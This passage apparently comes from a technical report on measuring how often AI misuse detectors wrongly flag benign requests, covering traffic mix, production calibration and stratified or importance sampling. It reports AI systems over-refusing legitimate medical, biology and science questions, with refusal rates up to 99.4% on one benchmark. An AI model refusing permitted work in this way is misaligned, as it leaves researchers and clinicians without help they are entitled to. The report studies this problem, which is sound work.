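The mix of requests can also affect which detector looks better. In the same set of results, the AlphaEvolve probe flagged slightly more ordinary prompts (0.05%) but only 2.0% of security questions. At face value, it has the lower overall FPR whenever security questions exceed about 0.25% of traffic. But it flagged three security questions against the other detector's nine, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

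Kramár and colleagues compare classifiers using a weighted error that gives false positives on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of those on security questions. They consider occasional flags on security questions acceptable. These weights reflect the developer's priorities, but an overall FPR must weight each kind of request by its share of traffic, so the combined error can't be used as an overall FPR.

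### From WildChat to production traffic

A detector's refusal rate can differ between a public dataset and a live service. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of *WildChat*. In production, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The two-stage cascade refused 0.036% in production, while its second stage flagged 0.1% of *WildChat* when used alone.

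All three production rates were lower than the calibration rate, so *WildChat* was a cautious choice for these systems. But the first two systems had the same rate on *WildChat* and differed by almost a factor of two in production, so no single correction factor would have predicted both production rates.

Differences in the mix of requests could produce this pattern. In the hypothetical example below, sensitive requests make up 1% of the public dataset, 0.3% of production traffic and 5% of traffic on a service for chemists.

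| Detector | FPR, ordinary requests | FPR, sensitive requests | Public dataset | Production | Service for chemists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06% | 4% | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.26% |
| B | 0.01% | 9% | 0.10% | 0.037% | 0.46% |

The two detectors look identical on the public dataset. Detector B flags half as many requests in production but nearly twice as many on the chemists' service.

The real gap may have other causes. The published figures are flag rates, which include correct flags, and *WildChat* may contain a larger share of misuse than production traffic. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, whose users may have asked for different things. The production figures cover only the first week after deployment. Without a breakdown by category, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each of these contributed.

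The paper mentions one difference between categories. When a linear probe and external classifiers were all set to refuse 0.1% of *WildChat*, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often, but the paper gives no figures. A company that serves scientists would need those figures before replacing an external classifier with a probe, even though both refuse the same share of *WildChat*.

Some test sets deliberately include difficult requests. For example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that seem harmful but mostly are not, among their harmless examples. They expected FPRs on this set to be much higher than on typical user traffic. Such a set helps compare detectors on hard cases, but the average FPR on it does not estimate the FPR in production.

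In *Gandalf the Red*, a study of defences against prompt attacks, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) model attackers and legitimate users as two separate distributions. They measure a defence's effect on legitimate users by the share of sessions that finish without a block, and they stress that the user distribution has to suit the application. The same defence can therefore block a different share of legitimate sessions on a general chatbot than on a customer-support tool.

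### Medicine and biology

Several studies from 2026 report very high refusal rates on harmless medical and scientific requests. They measure refusals by a whole system, and these may come from a misuse detector or from the language model itself. The studies therefore show how much refusal rates can differ between categories, but not the FPR of any particular detector.

The largest is *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in July, before Anthropic updated the biology safeguards.

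| Benchmark | Content | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exam questions | 12.4% of 2,450 |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 17.4% of 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% of 1,000 |
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% of 1,122 |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in each of these sets. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is compatible with such rates, since it averages over all users, most of whom were probably not asking about medicine.

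Even "medical exam questions" is too broad a category to have one stable refusal rate. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the refusals on MedQA but only 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered, which works out to refusal rates of about 30% for basic-science questions and 3% for clinical ones. An exam with the same two rates but only 20% basic science, instead of MedQA's 53%, would have an overall refusal rate of about 8%. A developer who tracked only "medicine" would see the FPR halve even though the rate for each kind of question had stayed the same.

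RareBench shows a different division. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. Refusal rates ranged from 48.8% to 99.7% across the collections that the cases came from. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusal counts add up to exactly 1,011, so the rates seem to come from the rerun. Cases in the collection with the highest rate were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. In the collection with the lowest rate, the cases that Fable 5 answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. A developer would have been unlikely to list phenylketonuria as a sensitive topic in advance, because nothing about it suggests a weapon.

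The researchers could not establish what caused the refusals. On the text version of MedXpertQA, 87% of the refusals contained no text, which suggests that something blocked the request before the model began to answer. The rest contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system then cut off. Both patterns are consistent with a separate classifier but don't prove that one was responsible.

Science questions outside medicine had similar problems. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The drop implies Fable 5 refused roughly 40% of the questions.

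Refusal rates also differ a great deal between models given the same benign requests. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, found that GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of its benign queries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the benign queries more often than the harmful ones, of which it refused 54.5%.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the task. Their benchmark, *RefusalBench*, has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in a set share a task and differ only in the target, for example a human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria and a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates include the dual-use prompts, so they are not false-positive rates.

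Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals follow a few standard templates and depend more on how users reach the model than on the model itself. If they are right, some of the refusals in studies like these come from safeguards around the model, though the benchmark does not show which ones.

### Toxicology and fiction

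The closest measurement for toxicology is in *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system for screening biological designs. *BioFirewall* tested several models on 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 100 standing in for harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37. The 12% assumed for toxicology questions in the traffic mix is within this range, but refusing to screen a sequence is only loosely comparable to flagging a question about poisons.

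As with penetration testing, whether toxicology belongs in the calculation depends on the policy. After the August update, Anthropic still deliberately sent toxicology, virology and molecular design requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model because it considers them dual-use. A policy like that removes toxicology questions from the traffic mix, which lowers the overall FPR from 1.0 to 0.4 in 10,000, although the system still flags the same 6,000 questions a day.

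A limited search found no published false-positive rate for a misuse detector on dark fiction, so the 0.3% in the traffic mix is only an assumption. There is reason to expect false flags there, because one of the prompts that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used to turn a language model into a detector includes a warning that harmful content may be "disguised as fiction". A thriller about a poisoner could easily resemble such content. If the true rate is about 0.3%, measuring it to within 50% would take about 5,000 benign fiction requests. If these make up 1% of traffic, collecting that many by random sampling would require half a million requests.

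## How can the rate be measured with less labelled data?

Running a detector on ten million requests takes only computing time, but a reviewer who knows the policy must decide whether each request is benign. Every false positive is a flagged request, so a developer with live traffic needs to label only flagged requests. Labelling 400 of them can give as much precision as labelling 1.8 million requests chosen at random. Without live traffic, the developer can collect extra requests from the sensitive categories. In the example below, this cuts the standard error from 32% of the rate to 12% with the number of labels fixed at 100,000, if the developer knows how common each category is.

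### Labelling only the flags

Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of 10 million requests. The developer picks 400 of the flags at random, and reviewers find that 240 are benign. That is 60%, so about 3,000 of the 5,000 flags are false, and

FPR ≈ (5,000/10,000,000) × (240/400) = 3 in 10,000.

Strictly, the developer should divide by the number of benign requests rather than all requests, but that number is unknown. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that the two divisors give similar results when true positives are rare. Even if 1% of requests were misuse, the FPR would be 3.03 in 10,000 instead of 3.00.

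With 400 labels, the 95% margin on the benign share is about 8% of its value. The number of flags also varies by chance, which brings the total margin to 8.5%. A random sample of benign requests would need about 530 false flags for the same precision, which at this false-positive rate means labelling 1.8 million requests.

The method requires fewer labels but just as much traffic. In 100,000 requests there would be only about 50 flags, 30 of them false. Even after reading all 50, the developer would know the rate only to within about 36%.

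The same labels can help set a stricter threshold. Each labelled flag represents 12.5 flags, so a target of one in ten thousand, or 1,000 false flags, corresponds to 80 benign flags in the sample. A threshold at the 80th-highest benign score among the labelled flags meets the target on average. A threshold at the 67th-highest meets it with 95% confidence.

These labels can't show how much misuse the detector misses, and neither can rereading only the flags in a test set. Medical screening trials have the same problem, known as verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that people who screened positive are more likely to get the definitive test, which is often invasive or expensive.

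### A month of shadow deployment

Shadow deployment provides the traffic for this method without refusing anyone's requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their production-grade system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The flag rate was 0.05% on real requests, with whatever topics and lengths users sent, so the FPR on that traffic was at most about 5 in 10,000.

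The paper does not report how many of the flags were benign. If 60% were, the FPR was 3 in 10,000, and if 10% were, it was 0.5 in 10,000. To meet a target of 1 in 10,000, at most 20% of the flags could be benign. Reviewers could check this with few labels. If they read 100 randomly chosen flags and found ten benign, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the benign share would be 16.4%, which corresponds to an FPR of about 0.8 in 10,000.

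The paper also gives neither the number of queries nor a confidence interval. These omissions probably matter less, since 10 million queries would give a margin of error of only about 3% on the flag rate. A change in traffic could have a larger effect. For example, December includes university holidays, so a month in term time might bring more chemistry coursework.

A shadow deployment also cannot show how people respond to a refusal. Some will reword a harmless request and try again, perhaps several times, and the system may flag each attempt. The flag rate could therefore be higher after launch than in the shadow deployment.

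### When nobody can read the traffic

Labelling flags means reading what users wrote, and a company may have promised some customers not to do that. Suppose reviewers can't read 20% of the 5,000 flags, and 60% of the rest are benign. The FPR is then between 2.4 in 10,000, if none of the unreadable flags are benign, and 3.4 in 10,000, if all of them are. If those customers are hospitals or laboratories, the higher figure is more plausible.

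Companies can reduce how much personal information reviewers see. Kramár and colleagues removed personal data from the Google traffic they used. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model does most of the labelling and people check a random subsample. Pinterest also limits who can see the data and how long it keeps them.

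Automatic labelling works better on flagged requests than on unselected traffic. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content as violating roughly doubles the measured share. Among flagged requests, benign requests and misuse are both common. If 60% are benign, a labeller that mislabels 5% of each kind would give a measured benign share of 59%.

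A new model has no traffic before launch, but the developer can run stored requests from an older model through it. A probe needs this step because it reads the new model's activations. However, people may ask a more capable model for different things, and in a stored conversation the user's second message responds to what the old model said. Kramár and colleagues faced a similar gap when they trained their probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another.

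### Sampling each category separately

A developer who has to collect and review benign requests before scoring them pays for every request, flagged or not. Random sampling then wastes most of the effort, because a few rare categories cause most of the false flags. Stratified sampling draws a separate sample from each category and combines the results using the category shares:

estimated FPR = Σ wₖ × p̂ₖ,

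where wₖ is the share of category k and p̂ₖ is the measured FPR in its sample of nₖ requests. If the true FPR in the category is pₖ, the variance of the estimate is

Σ wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ.

One more label in category k reduces this variance by about wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ². If the reduction were larger in one category than in another, moving a label to the first would improve the estimate. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which means that

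nₖ is proportional to wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. The table applies it to 100,000 labels and the earlier traffic mix, with FPRs of 0.001% for ordinary requests, 0.3% for dark fiction and 12% for toxicology questions.

| Category | Share of traffic | Labels, random sample | Labels, best allocation | False flags expected, random sample | False flags expected, best allocation |
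|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98.95% | 98,950 | 81,500 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dark fiction | 1% | 1,000 | 14,200 | 3 | 43 |
| Toxicology questions | 0.05% | 50 | 4,200 | 6 | 508 |

The standard error falls from 32% of the overall rate to 12%. A random sample would need about 680,000 labels to match that. Dividing the sample by category without changing how many examples come from each would only lower the standard error to 30%.

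Ordinary requests cause only a tenth of the false flags but still take more than 81% of the labels, because the category is so large that even a tiny FPR matters. If the detector flags none of the 81,500 ordinary requests, the upper confidence bound on their contribution to the overall rate is 0.36 in 10,000, more than three times the true value of 0.1. Adding 0.9 for the other two categories gives 1.26, so this sample could not show that the overall rate meets the target even if the other two rates were known exactly.

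If the developer has plenty of ordinary traffic but few sensitive requests, combining the two methods needs the fewest labels. Scoring 10 million ordinary requests and reading only the flagged ones would turn up about 100 false positives. Adding 15,000 labelled fiction requests and 5,000 labelled toxicology questions would give a standard error of about 5% with a fifth of the labels.

Labels may also differ in cost. If each label in category k costs cₖ, the best number of labels for that category is proportional to wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/cₖ). So if a toxicologist charges 25 times as much per label as an ordinary reviewer, the toxicologist should label a fifth as many questions, relative to the other categories, as the table suggests.

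### Choosing the allocation without knowing the rates

The best allocation of labels depends on the rates that the developer wants to measure. A small pilot can estimate those rates, but it will usually find no false flags among ordinary requests, which are the largest category. The estimated variance for that category is then zero, so the formula assigns it no more labels.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, simulated label allocation across five categories with error rates from 2% to 35%. Using a small pilot to allocate the labels gave a mean squared error 4 to 38 times that of the best allocation. The ratio was 5 to 79 for always choosing the category that currently looked most useful, and at most 1.5 for an equal split.

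One test used real comments from the web, sorted into five groups by a classifier's confidence. The best allocation gave the least confident group 703 of 2,000 labels, while the rule that followed current estimates gave it 1,506. Morikawa and colleagues draw a plausible variance for each group from a probability distribution, then give the next label to the group where it would help most. A group with few labels has a wide distribution, so it still has a chance of being chosen. The error with this method was within about 15% of the best possible in the simulation and 8% on the comments. The researchers also recommend giving every group a minimum number of labels.

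Their error rates were at least 2%, far above 0.001%, so a misuse detector would be a harder case. A rough allocation is good enough. In the three-category example, an equal split gives a standard error of 17%, compared with 12% for the best split. A developer could start from the rates of an earlier detector and use cautious upper bounds for categories where it had no false flags. Using too many labels to find the perfect split is wasteful because too much exploration amounts to almost uniform sampling, as *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) notes.

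### Uncertain and changing shares

Stratified sampling removes the random variation in how many questions of each type end up in the sample, but the estimate then depends on the assumed share of each type in traffic. If the developer thinks that toxicology questions make up 0.06% of traffic when the true share is 0.05%, the estimated overall rate will be 12% too high, and labelling more questions won't correct it.

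The shares themselves usually come from a sample. Sorting m random requests by topic adds about

[Σ wₖpₖ² − (Σ wₖpₖ)²]/m

to the variance. With 100,000 sorted requests, the standard error rises from 12% to 15% of the rate, and with a million it hardly changes. Sorting by topic is easier to automate than judging harm, so a million is realistic.

An automatic topic classifier makes mistakes, though. If it puts just 0.05% of ordinary requests in the toxicology category, the category's apparent share of traffic doubles. A developer who combines that share with the FPR on hand-picked toxicology questions would estimate an overall FPR of 1.6 in 10,000 instead of the correct 1.0. The developer can avoid this by using the same classifier to select the test questions. The misclassified requests then affect both the share and the measured FPR, and the errors cancel.

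Extra labels in the rare categories also make predictions for a different mix more precise. Suppose 2% of the questions sent to a service for chemistry students are about toxicology. The predicted FPR is about 24 in 10,000. Its standard error is 1 in 10,000 if the developer has 4,200 labelled toxicology questions, but would be 9 in 10,000 with the 50 from a random sample. The prediction also assumes that chemistry students' questions are no more likely to cause false flags than other people's, which may well be wrong if the students ask more advanced questions.

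### Sampling by score

Importance sampling takes the same idea down to single requests. The developer gives request i a known chance qᵢ of selection on each draw and corrects for it with a weight. For n draws from a pool of N requests,

estimated FPR = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ × (1/N)/qᵢ,

where Fᵢ is 1 if the request is benign and flagged, and 0 otherwise. A request that is ten times as likely to appear counts a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average. This holds for any choice of qᵢ that gives every possible false positive some chance of selection. As before, the pool stands in for the benign requests in it, since misuse is rare.

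If the threshold is fixed and scores are available for the whole pool, it is best to sample only flagged requests, as in the first example. Importance sampling is more useful when the detector takes too much compute to run on every request. A developer might run a probe on 10 million requests and use its scores to choose 10,000 for a large language-model classifier. Suppose half of these come from the 50,000 requests with the highest probe scores and half from the other 9.95 million. The weights are 0.01 for the first group and 1.99 for the second.

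Suppose the classifier's true FPR is one in ten thousand and 90% of its false flags fall in the high-scoring group. The sample will contain about 90 false flags from that group, which contribute 0.9 in 10,000 to the estimate. It has only a 5% chance of containing a false flag from the other group, but one such flag would add 2 in 10,000 and roughly triple the estimate. In the other 95% of samples, the developer would estimate a standard error of about 0.09 in 10,000, which is about a fifth of the true value of 0.46.

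A low effective sample size, (Σ vᵢ)²/Σ vᵢ², where vᵢ is the weight of draw i, is a common warning sign of uneven weights. Here it is about 5,050 out of 10,000, which seems high enough. But Dobi and colleagues found in a simulation that this measure barely changed when they made the risk scores less accurate, even though the confidence interval widened by up to 63%. They therefore also track how many violations each sample contains.

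Their system selects each item with probability proportional to its views times a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Favouring high scores too strongly can widen the interval. In another simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the interval by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as the score-weighted interval.

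Mixing in some random sampling limits the weights. If a tenth of the draws come at random from the whole pool, no weight can exceed ten. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) suggest such a mixture in *Needle in a Haystack* for developers who want to reuse the labels to measure something else. The cap would not help in the example above, where the largest weight is only 1.99. The problem there is that 5,000 draws are too few to find a false flag that occurs once in 100,000 requests.

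### Evidence from rare-event evaluation

Research on sampling by score has mostly measured F1, which combines missed positives and false alarms, rather than the FPR. Marchant and Rubinstein updated the selection probabilities as labels came in and tested the method on seven datasets. One involved matching product listings from two shops, where non-matches outnumbered matches by about 1,000 to one. On that dataset, random sampling and stratified sampling both had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that sampled by score. The stratified version drew from each group in proportion to its size, which also hardly helps in the traffic example. Random sampling was competitive when the two classes were about equally common.

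*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) studied image categories that made up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Sampling by score works best when the scores are accurate probabilities, but neural networks' scores often are not. The method therefore alternates between labelling images and using the labels to correct the scores. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, and its variance can be estimated from a single run.

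Poms and colleagues also save labels by leaving out images with low scores. They accept a small bias, because some of those images may be positives that the classifier missed. When measuring a detector's FPR, leaving out requests below the threshold does no harm, because none of them can be a false positive. But if the developer also wants to know how much misuse the detector misses, leaving out these requests could hide the missed cases, which all score below the threshold.

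### Synthetic and deliberately hard requests

If a category has too few real requests, experts or a language model can write some. These sets help find the kinds of harmless requests that a detector often flags. A thousand harmless security questions are enough to tell whether a detector flags 1% or 20% of them, whereas a random sample of traffic might contain only a handful of such questions.

The result is an FPR for that category only, so the developer still needs the category's share of traffic to work out its effect on the overall rate. If a set mixes several kinds of hard request, the developer should measure the FPR for each kind separately, because the average depends on how many of each kind the set happens to contain.

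Requests written for a test may also be easier or harder for the detector than real ones. If the writers keep rewording a prompt until the detector flags it, the flag rate on the finished set depends on how long they keep trying. If they generate test prompts in the same way as the training data, the detector will probably make fewer errors on them than on real requests. A developer with even 200 real requests from the category can compare the detector's scores on the real and written requests. If the real ones score clearly higher, the written set will understate the FPR.

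Written sets also leave out any category that nobody thought of. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless security questions and security conversations, but most of the probes were trained without long prompts, and the FPR was highest on those prompts.

### Averaging over a range of rates

Small benign sets can still help to compare detectors. With 10,000 benign requests, only ten score above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, so the detection rate measured there depends heavily on a few scores. The logarithmic version of AUROC that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used avoids relying on so few. Dividing that area by the width of its range, from 0.1% to 10%, gives an average detection rate:

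average = (1/ln 100) × ∫ D(f)/f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1,

where D(f) is the detection rate at an FPR of f. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary scale it would count only a tenth as much.

The average uses up to 1,000 of the highest benign scores, so it is steadier than any single point. But it can favour the wrong detector if the curves cross below the range, as in this invented example:

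| Detector | Detection at 10% FPR | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | Average from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 85% | 30% | 93% |
| B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

Detector A has the better average, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it catches less than half as much misuse as B. Extending the range down to that rate would show this difference, but would require at least 100,000 benign requests to get ten scores above the lowest threshold.

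The average is also not tied to a particular threshold, so a developer could not use even a perfect value to predict the FPR at the threshold in use. The FPRs in the average are also measured on the benign set. In the Anthropic study, that set included many harmless examples that seem harmful, so a threshold that flags 0.5% of the set might flag only one in ten thousand requests in ordinary traffic. The range from 0.1% to 10% may therefore be closer to real operating conditions than it looks, but only measurements on traffic, or reliable estimates of each category's share of traffic, could confirm that.
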